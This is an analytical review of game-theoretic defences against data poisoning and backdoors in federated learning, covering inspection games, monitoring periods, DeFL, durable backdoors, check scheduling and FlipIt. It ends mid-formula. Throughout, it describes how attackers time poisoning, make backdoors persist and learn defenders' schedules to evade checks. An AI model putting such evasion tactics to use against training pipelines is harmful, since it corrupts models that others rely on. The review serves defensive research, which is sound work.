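Sagduyu and colleagues estimated attack success on a public dataset of simulated traffic. The attacker altered a tenth of the harmless training messages on each compromised vehicle so that they resembled falsified ones, but did not change their labels. The defence scored each message labelled harmless on signs of tampering, such as an unusual distance from other harmless messages or many near-identical copies. It relabelled the most suspicious messages and removed some of the rest.

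Without the defence, attacks succeeded more often as the number of compromised vehicles grew, but with it their success rate stayed low. Accuracy on unaltered messages barely changed in either case. These experiments supply r_A and r_D but not the costs, which the paper varies over a range to map the four regions, using 40 compromised vehicles as its main example.

The paper then measures how much of the map each choice occupies, dividing the mixed region according to p_A and p_D. The areas for attacking and defending both grew with more compromised vehicles. It concludes that a larger Δ shifts the system towards no attack, which is right if Δ grows because the check improves. With the running example's success rates and both costs ranging from 0 to 1, attacking takes up 62% of the map, and cutting r_D to 0.1 reduces this to about 56%. But if Δ grows because undefended attacks succeed more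 often, the region in which nobody attacks shrinks.

These areas aren't probabilities of attack, either. Raising the top of the attack-cost range from 1 to 2 would cut the 62% to 31% without changing anything about the vehicles.

### Repetition and false alarms

The vehicle game is played once, before training, so p_D is the chance that a vehicle deploys the defence at all. The running example applies the formula to each round, which assumes that every round is a new game, but a real attacker can watch several rounds and wait. *StratFL* (2026) models a server and a covert poisoner who cannot see each other's decisions and revise their beliefs as training goes on.

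The number of compromised vehicles is also fixed in advance, and c_A doesn't rise with it. An attacker who could choose the number would therefore compromise as many vehicles as possible. The game includes no penalty for an attacker who is caught.

The payoffs also leave out false alarms. Sagduyu and colleagues justify this by noting that accuracy on unaltered messages stays nearly constant, but a defence can discard honest data without changing average accuracy much. An earlier paper with several of the same authors shows that false alarms can be common. In *Targeted Attacks and Defenses for Distributed Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks*, Demir, Erpek and colleagues (2025) tested a different defence on the same dataset, against an attacker who changed labels. The defence caught 78% of the poisoned samples but wrongly flagged 27% of the harmless ones.

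The attacker had poisoned 443 of 1,582 samples. If the 27% applies to all the honest samples, the defence discarded about 308 of them to remove 346 poisoned ones. It still improved detection of malicious messages by 23% on average. Computing time hardly mattered, since the defence took under a second and training took 4.6 seconds in each of 201 rounds.

In the running example, $1,000 of the $1,200 cost of a check comes from lost accuracy and harm to honest clients. If the server's operator counted only the $200 of computing, they would set c_D to 0.02. The server would still check 83% of the time, but the operator would expect attacks in 3% of rounds instead of 20%, and a loss of 0.03 instead of 0.16.

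False alarms also matter when deciding how strict a check should be. Avenhaus and colleagues treat inspection as an extension of statistical hypothesis testing, where a stricter test misses fewer violations but accuses more innocent people. In the vehicle game, the threshold for suspicion is fixed, so the defender can only turn the check on or off. A server that could adjust the threshold would choose r_D and c_D together.

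### Choosing which clients to admit

A server can also protect itself by leaving clients out. Sagduyu, Erpek and Shi (2023), in *Securing NextG Systems against Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning*, studied radio sensors that train a model to tell two kinds of signal apart. The server chooses which sensors to admit, and the attacker chooses which to poison by changing the labels on their data. The server's payoff is the model's accuracy minus a penalty for each client it admits. The attacker's payoff is the negative of the accuracy, minus a penalty for each client it poisons. The server's penalty is for admitting clients, whereas c_D is for defending against them.

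The analysis starts with the best and worst cases. Suppose the attacker has poisoned three of ten clients and the server admits eight. At best, the server rejects two poisoned clients and admits one. At worst, it admits all three. A server that picks clients at random admits 2.4 poisoned ones on average.

With two clients, the server admits each with probability q and the attacker poisons each with probability p. In the symmetric mixed equilibrium, admitting one more client raises expected accuracy by exactly the amount subtracted from the server's payoff for admitting it, and poisoning one more lowers expected accuracy by exactly the amount subtracted from the attacker's payoff for poisoning it. As these amounts rose in the experiments, the server admitted clients less often. The attacker responded by attacking more, so its payoff did not fall.

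With more clients, the server chooses how many to admit, the attacker chooses how many to poison, and the number of poisoned clients admitted depends on chance. If the server admits two of four clients and the attacker poisons one, the poisoned client is admitted half the time. A solution is a number admitted and a number poisoned that are best responses to each other. Such a pair need not exist, as in the truck and cart example. In the reported results, the server's payoff per client fell as the federation grew, and the attacker's payoff rose. Raising both costs reduced the attacker's payoff and eventually improved the server's, probably because the attacker can respond by poisoning fewer clients, which isn't possible in the vehicle game.

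The main weakness of this defence is that the server learns nothing about the clients it is choosing between, so it can reduce the number of poisoned clients only by turning away honest ones at the same rate. But the server doesn't need to see any updates, so the defence would still work under secure aggregation, where most checks don't.

### When players know only bounds on the payoffs

All of these calculations assume that both sides know the payoffs. *A Game-theoretic Framework for Privacy-preserving Federated Learning* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2023) drops that assumption in a game about privacy, where the server attacks and the clients defend. The server follows the training protocol but tries to reconstruct clients' private data from their updates. It chooses how many passes of a reconstruction algorithm to run, with zero meaning no attack. Each client chooses how much to distort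 its update before sending it, which protects its data but makes the shared model worse.

A client's payoff is a weighted sum of model quality minus privacy loss and the cost of protection. The server's payoff is the privacy it gains minus the cost of its passes. Nobody knows these values exactly, so an "oracle" gives each player a lower and an upper bound. In practice, the oracle might be a theoretical analysis or an industry standard. In a robust equilibrium, each player chooses the best action according to those bounds, for example by maximising its worst-case payoff.

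The main theorem requires that, for an equilibrium with no attack, the attacker must not benefit from attacking even when clients leave their updates unprotected. The reasoning is the same as in the inspection game. If clients knew that no attack was coming, they would stop spending resources on protection, so protection can't be what deters the attacker.

However, the paper's assumptions appear to rule out this equilibrium. The cost of T passes is 1 − 1/T^y, where y is a positive constant, so the cost of a single pass is zero. The bounds in the appendix imply that one pass against an unprotected client reveals at least a little, so the server always gains by trying it. The proof also sets a derivative to zero to find the attacker's best number of passes, but under the stated assumptions the payoff is lowest at that point. A second theorem, on attacks that stay below a chosen number of passes,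 relies on the same step. Adding a fixed cost of starting an attack, like c_A, would make a no-attack equilibrium possible again.

Zhang and colleagues also let the oracle privately suggest an action to each player, drawn from probabilities that everyone knows. They look for cases where both players follow the suggestions and the oracle always tells the attacker to give up. But a client who knows that the attacker always receives this advice has no reason to pay for protection. Both players will therefore follow the advice only if the attacker would not gain from attacking an unprotected client, which was already the condition without an oracle. The paper plots its formulas but reports no experiments.

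Bounds are still a sensible way to handle c_A. If the operator of the running example knows only that c_A lies between 0.2 and 0.4, p_D lies between 67% and 100%. Assuming that the attacker judges by the worst case favors the defender, because such an attacker stays away whenever a loss is possible. A cautious operator should assume a bolder attacker and a low c_A, and check at a rate near the top of the range for p_D.

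## Choosing the round at which to start removing clients

The checking rates so far assume that a check works equally well in every round. A check that decides which clients to remove may work less well in the first rounds, when the server has seen little of how any client behaves. The server can therefore start with a monitoring period in which it observes clients but removes none, but attackers can exploit those rounds too.

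Lyu and colleagues suggested that researchers study the timing of defences. Al Mallah, Badu-Marfo and Farooq (2021) took up this suggestion in *On the Initial Behavior Monitoring Issues in Federated Learning*. They knew of no earlier work that had tried a monitoring period.

### An experiment with three starting rounds

Ten simulated clients trained one model on MNIST's handwritten digits and another on CIFAR10's photographs. Malicious clients sent random numbers instead of real updates, which is untargeted poisoning. In the constant attack, the same clients did this in every round. In the pretence attack, they behaved honestly for a fixed number of rounds before attacking. In the randomised attack, each malicious client switched between honest and malicious behaviour with some probability.

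The server held a small set of labelled examples and measured every client's error on them in each round. If a client's error hadn't fallen since the previous round, the client didn't seem to be learning, and the server removed it. Removal began at round 0, 10 or 40. The table gives the MNIST model's accuracy at round 58. Some values are calculated from the differences that Al Mallah and colleagues report.

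| Attack on MNIST | No removal | From round 0 | From round 10 | From round 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Pretence | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Randomised | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.22 |

Starting at round 10 was best against all three attacks, though by only one point against pretence. On CIFAR10, starting at round 10 instead of 0 added 13 points under the constant attack, 8 under pretence and nothing under the randomised attack. Starting at round 40 instead of 10 subtracted 10 points under the constant attack and 3 under the randomised one, but added 2 under pretence.

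Al Mallah and colleagues attribute this to noise. In the first rounds even honest clients learn erratically, so the server cannot tell them from malicious ones. It removes some honest clients and keeps some malicious ones. If it waits too long, the attackers have time to do damage. This explanation fits well with the result for the constant attack on MNIST, where removing clients from the start gave 0.72, worse than the 0.75 with no defence. The server was probably discarding honest work.

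### Whether noise explains the result

The detection scores support the explanation less well. Precision is the share of flagged clients that are malicious, and recall is the share of malicious clients that the server flags. If early noise were the problem, waiting ten rounds should clearly improve these scores. It did on CIFAR10, but on MNIST a combined score that gives recall more weight was almost the same whether removal started at round 0 or round 10, although accuracy under the constant attack differed by ten points.

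When removal started at round 0 on MNIST, precision was above recall in nearly every round, which means that missed attackers outnumbered wrongly accused honest clients. When removal started at round 10, recall was usually higher, so there were more wrong accusations than missed attackers. This is surprising if waiting is supposed to help by sparing honest clients. Al Mallah and colleagues accept the extra accusations because they consider a missed attacker worse than a lost honest client.

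A simpler explanation may be that the server compares each client with that client's own history, and no client has any history at round 0. Two or three rounds might be enough, but the experiment included no start between rounds 0 and 10. The reported accuracies are also from round 58, so the model had 48 rounds to recover if removal began at round 10 but only 18 if it began at round 40.

According to the paper, the random numbers used in the attack had a standard deviation of two million, which is hard to reconcile with the results. Averaging one such update with nine honest ones would move a typical parameter by about 200,000, so the undefended model should have been left guessing, with an accuracy near 0.10. Its accuracy was 0.75 and 0.89 under two of the attacks, so the exponent in the reported standard deviation may be a misprint. Al Mallah and colleagues also don't give the number of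 malicious clients or say whether they repeated the runs, so differences of a few points could be due to chance.

Even if the result is sound, other servers can't simply copy the figure of ten rounds. Every client in the experiment had a copy of the whole training set, so honest updates differed only because clients happened to draw different examples from it. Hospitals with different patients would send much more varied updates, and a server might need far longer to learn what is normal for each hospital.

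The paper's formula for the waiting time doesn't help with this. It amounts to

W = min(F, A, D)

where F depends on the training task, A on the pattern of attack and D on the defence. Al Mallah and colleagues give no way of calculating any of the three, and the server doesn't know the pattern of attack in advance. Taking the minimum also looks wrong if D is the time a detector needs to become reliable. Suppose it needs 20 rounds and an attack does lasting damage after 5. The formula then tells the server to start at round 5, with a detector that isn't ready. Their practical alternative is to compare precision and recall for several waiting times on a subset of clients, but this requires knowing which clients are malicious, so it works only in a simulation.

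An attacker who learns the waiting time can behave well until it ends or poison freely during it. In the running example, each unchecked round is worth 0.5 to an attacker. But that figure holds only if the damage lasts until training ends, and damage from the first rounds may not.

### Early damage that later training does not repair

*Seizing Critical Learning Periods in Federated Learning* (Yan, Wang and Li, 2022) found that a federated model's final accuracy depends heavily on the first phase of training, called the critical learning period. Small errors in the updates during this phase can do harm that no amount of later training undoes. *Enhancing Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning via Critical Learning Periods* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that attackers can exploit this by varying the number of malicious clients over training, which makes poisoning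 more harmful and more resistant to defences than keeping the number fixed.

If the opening rounds matter this much, a monitoring period leaves the model unprotected at the worst time. Yan, Wang and colleagues, in *DeFL* (2023), therefore propose the opposite schedule, with strict removal at the start and milder treatment later. Their server calculates G, a weighted sum of the squared lengths of the clients' gradients (the changes that their data call for) across all layers of the model. It treats round t as part of the critical period if

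(G_t − G_{t−1}) / G_{t−1} ≥ 0.05

During the critical period, a flagged client gets no weight in the average. Afterwards its weight depends on its record. If the server has judged it honest h times and flagged it m times, its data count is multiplied by

(h + 1) / (h + m + 2)

A client judged honest eight times and flagged twice keeps 9/12, or 75%, of its usual weight. With the counts reversed it keeps 25%.

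The experiments used 128 clients with very uneven data. The server picked 32 clients in each of 200 rounds, four of them malicious, and the results are averages over 100 runs. The detector caught 97% to 100% of the malicious clients and wrongly flagged 1% to 9% of the honest ones. For one network trained on CIFAR10, the paper's score for attack impact was 4.6 to 9.8 with DeFL and 34 to 45 with the trimmed mean.

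These results show that DeFL worked well against untargeted poisoning, but they don't show that its early strictness was the reason. When Yan and colleagues raised the threshold from 5% to as high as 50%, fewer rounds counted as critical, which shortened the strict phase, yet final accuracy hardly fell. The record-based weights may explain most of DeFL's success. The attackers were also active throughout training, so the experiments don't compare early poisoning with late poisoning.

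If DeFL's detector finds no malicious client, it lowers its standard until it flags a client. In a round without attackers, the server therefore penalises at least one honest client out of 32.

The disagreement with Al Mallah and colleagues is smaller than it looks. *DeFL* excludes a flagged client from the average for one round, and the client can return the next time the server picks it. Wrongly flagging a client in round 3 therefore loses one update, whereas expelling the client would lose all its later updates.

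### Damage that fades before the model is finished

In other experiments, late poisoning was more dangerous than early poisoning. In *Data Poisoning and Leakage Analysis in Federated Learning*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained a CIFAR10 model for 200 rounds while attackers mislabelled one class of photographs. The attackers held only 10% of the clients but sent 60% to 90% of the updates because they made themselves available so often. Later honest training repaired the damage when they attacked only in the first 120 rounds, but the finished model still misclassified the target class when they attacked only in the last 60.

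This result partly reflects how long the model had to recover, since 80 honest rounds followed the early attacks and none followed the late ones. In a further test, the effects lasted about 30 to 50 rounds. Wei and colleagues also point out that honest updates shrink as the model converges while poisoned ones stay large, which gives a late attacker more influence. However, an attacker can start too late, because poisoning usually takes several rounds to work.

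Backdoors showed a similar pattern in the older studies. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018), backdoors planted in a word-prediction model in the very early rounds quickly disappeared, but those planted after round 1,000, about 90% of the way through training, tended to last. Honest updates are large early in training and overwrite the backdoor, but later they mostly cancel one another out.

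*BaFFLe* (2020) describes a test of something close to a long monitoring period. The server left its detector off until round 530, when the model was becoming stable, and the attacker planted backdoors at rounds 100 and 300. On CIFAR10, both backdoors faded within a round. The attacker made 12 more attempts between rounds 530 and 680, and across the datasets the detector missed only one. Waiting did no lasting harm there, but each early attack lasted only one round, which is much milder than ten or forty rounds of continuous poisoning.

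Newer attacks make waiting look riskier because their backdoors can persist long after the attackers are removed. *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) describes an experiment in which malicious clients took part for 400 rounds before all of them were removed. Two older kinds of backdoor gradually faded, but the new kind remained highly effective under honest training, even though the server had been running a defence called FLAME. *STAIN-FL* (2026) reports a backdoor whose success rate had not settled below 20% even 919 rounds after the attack ended.

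The most dangerous phase of training varies between attacks, so a server can't guard one phase and ignore the rest. In *Maximizing Uncertainty for Federated learning via Bayesian Optimisation-based Model Poisoning* (2025), where two of six clients were malicious, poisoning had the most effect early in training, when it may also have been easier to detect. *Multi-Target Federated Backdoor Attack Based on Feature Aggregation* (2025) compares backdoor attacks that started anywhere from round 1 to round 450 and then continued. The attacks worked best when they started between rounds 100 and 200, as the model approached convergence. Later starts may have left too little time for the backdoor to take hold.

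An attacker needs the damage to last until people use the model. Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2026), in *The Power of Backdoor Absorption in Community Training*, define a backdoor's absorption lifespan as the number of honest steps after the attack during which its success rate stays above a chosen threshold. This definition also applies to averaging, but their numbers don't, because they study a system in which one trainer at a time updates the model. If a backdoor lasts 50 rounds, an attack that ends 80 rounds before release has failed. An attacker who knows the release date can poison the last few rounds, so Seddik and colleagues assume that the owner keeps the date secret.

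The inspection game can take account of fading. Let s be the chance that damage from a given round survives until release. In the running example, an attack on an unchecked round then succeeds with probability 0.8s and one on a checked round with probability 0.2s, assuming the check does not affect survival. Attacking costs 0.3, so it pays only if s is above 0.375. If s is 0.5, the server needs to check

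p_D = (0.4 − 0.3) / (0.4 − 0.1) = 33%

of such rounds, compared with 83% if all damage survives.

The server should estimate s from the most durable backdoor attack it can find, because the attacker will choose a durable backdoor if it can. Relying on the older experiments, in which backdoors faded, could lead the server to run too few intensive checks early on. Even a backdoor that later fades can harm clients who use the model during training, as many would once its accuracy is acceptable.

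### Protecting the model first and excluding clients later

The evidence fits best with separating two decisions that a monitoring period combines, which are when to limit the harm from updates and when to permanently exclude clients. The server can start limiting harm in the first round, since it can easily reverse that step, and delay only the exclusions.

**The server should limit the size of every update from round 1.** Norm-bounding doesn't require it to judge which clients are malicious, so it has no reason to wait for a history of their updates. Tests by Shejwalkar and colleagues support using norm-bounding against untargeted poisoning, but they didn't cover backdoors. Wei and colleagues observed that honest updates are usually larger in early rounds, so a fixed limit would either shrink honest updates at the start or be too loose at the end. The server could instead set a new limit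 each round, for example the median norm of the updates it receives.

The server should drop or down-weight suspicious updates for one round at a time and record each flag. The DeFL results directly support this combination, at least for untargeted poisoning when an eighth of the clients are malicious. They don't show whether the server should be stricter at the start. Since these checks take more computation than norm-bounding, the server can run them at the rate given by the inspection game.

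**The server should exclude a client only after repeated flags.** The case for waiting here rests more on arithmetic than on the 2021 experiment. If a detector wrongly flags an honest client 9% of the time, the worst rate reported for DeFL, and one flag means expulsion, the client has a 61% chance of being expelled within ten appearances. Requiring five flags in ten appearances lowers that chance to about 0.1%. A client that attacks every time and is flagged 97% of the time would still almost certainly be expelled.

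That calculation treats the flags as independent, which they won't be for a hospital with unusual patients. If the detector flags that hospital's updates half the time, the hospital has a 62% chance of expulsion even under the five-flag rule, so a person should review the case before the server expels the hospital. An attacker can also stay under the limit by attacking in only four of every ten appearances.

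The operator should set the length of the monitoring period in appearances per client rather than in rounds. With 32 of 128 clients in each round, a client needs about 40 rounds to appear ten times. No experiment here establishes that ten is the right number, and the operator would have to choose it by simulation on data like the federation's own.

The server needs to check the model again after excluding a client, because a backdoor can remain after the client that planted it is gone, as the durable backdoors of 2025 and 2026 show. If the server has saved earlier copies of the model, it can return to one from before the excluded client first took part and train again from there. This discards the training from all the rounds in between, and none of these studies tested this approach.

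A server that can't recognise returning phones can't keep a record of each one or enforce an exclusion, so it has to rely on bounding updates and dropping suspicious ones in every round until release.

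## Scheduling checks against an attacker who waits

After a server decides how often to check for poisoning, it still has to choose which rounds to check. The one-round inspection game can't guide that choice because it doesn't model an attacker who watches and waits.

### One check in three rounds

Suppose the server can make a fixed number of checks over a known number of rounds. Dresher (1962) posed this problem in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, for treaties that let an inspector examine only a few items from an assembly line, or a few of the seismic events that might be nuclear tests. In Dresher's version, the inspectee breaks the rule at most once and can count the inspector's visits. Von Stengel (2014) solved a more general version in *Recursive Inspection Games*.

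In one example, the game has three rounds and the server can check one of them. The server gets 1 if it checks the round under attack, −1 if it misses the attack and 0 if there is no attack, and the attacker gets the negative of the server's payoff. A check always catches an attack in the same round, and catching it ends the game.

We can solve this by starting from the last round. If the check is unused, the attacker does not attack and both sides get 0. If the server has already used it, the attacker attacks safely and the server gets −1. With two rounds left and the check unused, the server's payoffs are therefore as follows.

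| | No attack now | Attack now |
|---|---|---|
| Check now | −1 | 1 |
| Save the check | 0 | −1 |

The top-left entry is −1 because a server that checks too early leaves the last round unchecked, and the attacker can strike then. If the server checks with probability p_D, its expected payoff is −p_D when the attacker waits and 2p_D − 1 when the attacker strikes. These are equal at p_D = 1/3, where the server's expected payoff is −1/3.

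With three rounds left, only the bottom-left payoff changes. Saving the check while the attacker waits now leads to the two-round game, which is worth −1/3 to the server. The two expectations are equal when

−p_D − (1 − p_D)/3 = 2p_D − 1

which gives p_D = 1/4 and an expected loss of 1/2. So the server should check round one with probability 1/4. If it hasn't used the check, it should check round two with probability 1/3, and otherwise it should check round three.

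At the start, the check has a 1/4 chance of falling in round one, a 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/4 chance of falling in round two and a 1/2 chance of falling in round three. The last round gets half because waiting is safe for the attacker. An attacker who strikes in round one risks losing 1, but one who reaches round three and sees the check unused leaves without striking and gets 0. If the server gave each round a 1/3 chance, the attacker would wait for the check to pass and then strike. This works whenever the check falls in round one or two, so the server's expected loss would rise from 1/2 to 2/3.

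### More rounds and more checks

Von Stengel gives a formula for any number of rounds n and checks m. Let b be what the attacker loses when the server catches it, as a multiple of what a successful attack gains, and let

S(n, m) = Σ_{i=0}^{m} C(n, i) · b^(m−i)

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i rounds out of n. While the server has some checks left, but fewer than the remaining rounds, it should check the current round with probability S(n − 1, m − 1)/S(n, m). If each side's gain is the other's loss and the attacker strikes at most once, the expected loss is C(n − 1, m)/S(n, m).

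For ten rounds, three checks and b = 1, S(10, 3) is 1 + 10 + 45 + 120 = 176 and S(9, 2) is 46. The server checks the first round with probability 46/176, or 26%. Its expected loss is 84/176, or 0.48.

| Checks in ten rounds | Chance of checking round one | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 0.82 |
| 3 | 26% | 0.48 |
| 5 | 40% | 0.20 |
| 8 | 50% | 0.01 |

Even with eight checks for ten rounds, the server checks the first round only half the time. With these payoffs, a 50% chance of a check is enough to make an attacker only break even on average, so the server gains more by saving its remaining checks for later rounds.

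If b = 0, a caught attacker loses only the chance to try again. The probability of a check in the first round is then m/n, and every set of m rounds is equally likely to be checked. The last round gets extra weight only because of the penalty. With a single check, the last round is 1 + b times as likely to be checked as any other.

The running example fits this scheme if the attacker attacks only once. An attack is worth 0.5 to the attacker in an unchecked round and −0.1 in a checked one, so b is 0.2. With one check for three rounds, the server should check each of the first two rounds with probability 31% and the last with probability 38%. These probabilities depend only on the attacker's payoffs, as in the one-round game. Von Stengel's extension to payoffs that aren't exact opposites gives the server's expected loss for each budget.

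| Checks in three rounds | Loss from poisoning | Price of the checks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.36 |

Each additional check saves the server more than the one before it, so a server in this position should run all three if it can. This holds only if the attacker knows how many checks the server can run and believes it will run them all. In a longer run, checking every round can do the server more harm than an attack would, because the total loss from checking grows each round while the damage from a single attack stays the same. At a loss of 0.12 per check, seven checks lose the server 0.84, compared with 0.80 from one unchecked attack.

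### What the server and the attacker can see

A server normally can't tell whether someone poisoned a round it didn't check. Von Stengel proves that the inspector's best probabilities are the same whether the inspectee plans one violation or several, and whether or not earlier ones succeeded. The server can therefore follow its checking schedule without knowing what it has missed. He shows that this result depends on the penalty staying proportional to what the next violation would have gained.

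The number of planned attacks does change the damage. If the attacker in the three-round game can attack twice, gaining 1 each time, the expected loss rises from 1/2 to 3/4. But some backdoors take hold only after several poisoned rounds. If the first poisoned round gains nothing and the second gains 1, the expected loss falls to 1/4, and the schedule is still 25%, 25% and 50%.

Whether the attacker can see past checks matters more. Dresher's inspectee sees each inspection, but a client may not know that the server has checked anything. If the attacker can't observe past checks, the server can give each of the three rounds an equal chance of being checked. An attack in any round then succeeds with probability 2/3 and fails with probability 1/3, so the expected loss is 1/3 instead of 1/2.

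Some checks are easier to hide than others. Aggregating with a median or Krum changes the model that every client downloads in the next round, so an attacker can check whether the effect of its own update is missing. A test that only flags a client for the server to act on later leaves no such trace, but it doesn't protect the round in which it runs.

### When damage differs by round

Von Stengel lets the gain from a violation depend on how many violations have already succeeded, because the last batch of stolen nuclear material may be the one that completes a bomb. The gain doesn't depend on the round, whereas poisoning does more damage in some rounds than in others. The same backward calculation can allow for this.

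Suppose a successful attack in the last round does twice the usual damage, while the attacker still loses 1 if a check catches it. A server that uses its check early then faces a loss of 2 in the last round, so it should check with probability 1/4 instead of 1/3 when two rounds are left, and 1/7 instead of 1/4 when three are left. The table shows the chances as seen from the start, rounded to whole percentages.

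| Damage in rounds 1, 2 and 3 | Check in round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 25% | 25% | 50% | 0.50 |
| 2, 1, 1 | 45% | 18% | 36% | 0.64 |
| 1, 1, 2 | 14% | 21% | 64% | 0.71 |

The second row corresponds to the claim that early poisoning does lasting harm, and the third to the experiments in which early damage faded. Late damage is worse for the server because it rewards waiting, which the attacker already wanted to do. Even when the first round is the most dangerous, the server needs to check the last round more than a third of the time.

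All these schedules depend on both sides knowing which round is last. If the owner keeps the release date secret, as Seddik and colleagues assume, there is less reason to save so many checks until the end.

### Hidden takeovers with no last round

A company that keeps retraining its keyboard model has no last round. *FlipIt* (Van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) analyses a contest that also has no last round, motivated by long, hidden intrusions into computer systems. An attacker and a defender compete for one resource, such as a password or a server. Either can take control at any moment by making a move. Neither sees the other's moves, and a player finds out who was in control only by moving. Each player's score is the share of time it holds the resource, minus a fixed penalty multiplied by its number of moves per unit of time.

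In the simplest version, both play periodically. Each picks its first move at random and then moves at equal intervals. Let the defender move f_D times a day at a cost of k_D per move, and the attacker f_A times at a cost of k_A, with costs measured in days of control. Suppose the defender moves at least as often as the attacker. The attacker then makes a move in a fraction f_A/f_D of the gaps between the defender's moves, and on average it lands halfway through the gap. So it holds the resource for f_A/(2f_D) of the time, and the scores are

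attacker: f_A/(2f_D) − k_A · f_A

defender: 1 − f_A/(2f_D) − k_D · f_D

Each attacking move gains 1/(2f_D) days of control and costs k_A. If the gain is larger, the attacker wants to move more often, and if it is smaller, the attacker wants to stop. An equilibrium with both players active therefore needs the two to be equal, which fixes the defender's rate. The attacker's rate has to be the one at which the defender can't improve its score by speeding up or slowing down. For k_D below k_A, this gives

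f_D = 1/(2k_A)

f_A = k_D/(2k_A²)

In one case in the paper, k_D = 1 and k_A = 1.5. The defender moves every 3 days and the attacker every 4.5. The attacker is in control a third of the time, but the cost of its moves equals that gain, so it scores 0. The defender is in control two-thirds of the time and scores 1/3. As in the inspection game, the defender's rate depends only on the attacker's cost.

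The defender can do better if the attacker learns the defender's rate in advance. If the defender moves slightly more often than once every 3 days, each attacking move loses money on average, so a rational attacker gives up. The defender's score then rises from 1/3 to almost 2/3, much as the truck owner's profit rose when she announced her odds.

### Why a timetable fails

Periodic play does well only while the attacker learns nothing during the game. Van Dijk and colleagues also consider an attacker who, each time it moves, learns exactly when the defender last moved. If the defender keeps a fixed timetable, this attacker moves immediately after each of the defender's moves and holds the resource almost all the time. To drive it out, the defender in the example would have to move more often than once every 1.5 days, which is twice the earlier rate.

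The server can instead choose the gaps between checks at random from an exponential distribution. The chance of a check in the next hour is then the same however long ago the last one was, so knowing when it happened doesn't help the attacker. The paper proves that the attacker's best reply is to ignore this information and attack at regular intervals, or not to attack at all.

If the defender can move often enough to drive the attacker out, both kinds of schedule give it a score of about 1/3 in the example. If it moves less often, the choice of schedule matters. At one move every 2 days on average, the defender loses control almost completely on a fixed timetable, but with exponentially distributed gaps between moves it is in control about 65% of the time, according to the paper's formulas.

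In a training run, the equivalent of exponential gaps is an independent random draw in each round, with an 83% chance of checking in the running example. A server that checks five rounds and skips the sixth has the same average rate, but an attacker who has noticed the pattern poisons every sixth round and gains 0.5 each time. Over six rounds, the server loses 0.60 to checking and 0.80 to the attack, an average of 0.23 per round, compared with 0.16 in the random equilibrium.

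Greige and Chin (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning in FlipIt*, describe the choice as a trade-off between unpredictability and spacing. Exponential gaps are perfectly unpredictable, but they sometimes put two moves close together, which wastes the second. As a compromise, Van Dijk and colleagues had the defender wait a fixed time and then a random time after each move. In their simulations with the same cost ratio of 1.5, this raised the defender's score from 0.33 to 0.63.

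That compromise would be risky for a server checking for poisoning, because an attacker who finds out that a check has just taken place knows that the next few rounds are safe to poison. In FlipIt, the defender's next move ends whatever control the attacker gained in that time, but poison from those rounds can stay in the model.

### Attackers who learn the schedule

An attacker can learn when to move without being told the timetable. In *QFlip*, Oakley and Oprea (2019) built a player that starts with no knowledge of its opponent and learns by trial and error. At each step, it moves or waits based on the time since its own last move and since its opponent's last known move. It keeps a running estimate of how well each choice has worked in each situation. Retaking control earns a reward, and moving while already in control is a waste.

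Oakley and Oprea prove that their learning player learns the best reply to a periodic opponent, which is to move right after it. In experiments, the player also reached the best reply to an opponent with exponentially distributed gaps between moves. They compared it with a "greedy" strategy that is given the opponent's exact distribution of gaps and maximises the benefit up to its own next move. The learning player scored 5% to 50% more than the greedy one against periodic opponents, and 15% more when the opponent drew its gaps uniformly from a fixed range.

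Greige and Chin replaced the table of estimates with a neural network. Each step in control added 1 to the score, and each move subtracted 4. Against an opponent that moved every 50 steps, the network's score rose to the maximum possible. The network could not predict the moves of opponents with exponentially distributed gaps between moves, but it still beat them by learning how often to move.

These results give reason to avoid fixed timetables, but they don't show how quickly an attacker could learn one in a real federation. The learners were told exactly what the opponent's last move was, whereas a poisoner has to guess it from the models it receives. FlipIt also scores players over an endless game, so slow learning doesn't lower a player's long-run score, but a phone model may train for only 500 rounds. In both papers the opponent never changed its strategy, so neither shows what happens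 when a server notices that an attacker has adapted and changes its own schedule in response.

### A check does not restore the model

A move in FlipIt reveals who was in control and takes control back. A check in federated learning usually does neither for past rounds. For example, aggregating this round's updates with a median does not remove a backdoor planted 20 rounds ago. Van Dijk and colleagues draw a similar distinction for computers, where patching a machine may not remove an intruder who got in through an unknown flaw, but reinstalling its software does.

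For a check to work like a move in FlipIt, the server would also have to roll back to an earlier copy of the model. If it did this at every check, training would make little or no progress, so the server needs some evidence of poisoning first. *FlipThem*, a paper on contests over several resources, describes a closer variant by Pham and Cid, in which players can test whether they control the resource before spending effort to retake it. Greige and Chin suggested a similar lightweight test as an extension of their own work.

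Whether to roll back then depends on how strong the evidence is. Suppose each round of training costs $200 and the server's last trusted copy of the model is 20 rounds old, so rolling back costs $4,000. If poisoning would do $10,000 of damage and the old copy is clean, the server should roll back once it estimates that poisoning is more than 40% likely. An older copy is more likely to be clean, but rolling back to it costs more, which raises the threshold. At 50 rounds, rolling back costs $10,000, as much as the damage.

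The server may be able to repair the model with less work if it knows who was responsible. *Differential privacy and game theory in cybersecurity* (Zhang, 2024) presents an algorithm called FedRecovery, which uses clients' earlier updates to remove one client's influence. It adds some noise, which is meant to make the result statistically indistinguishable from a model retrained without that client. Zhang designed it for clients who want the model to forget their data. To use it against poisoning, the server would first have to identify the attacker. It would also need stored updates from individual clients, which it doesn't have under secure aggregation.

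The payoffs also differ, because a FlipIt attacker gains from every hour of control, while a poisoning attacker gains nothing if the poison fades before anyone uses the model. The equilibrium rates above therefore can't be used as checking rates for a training run, and only the advice to randomise carries over.

### An attacker who poisons on and off

*StratFL* returns to federated learning and models a waiting attacker directly. The attacker controls some of the clients and in each round chooses a strength a between 0 and 1. If g is the honest gradient, a compromised client uses

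(1 − 2a) · g

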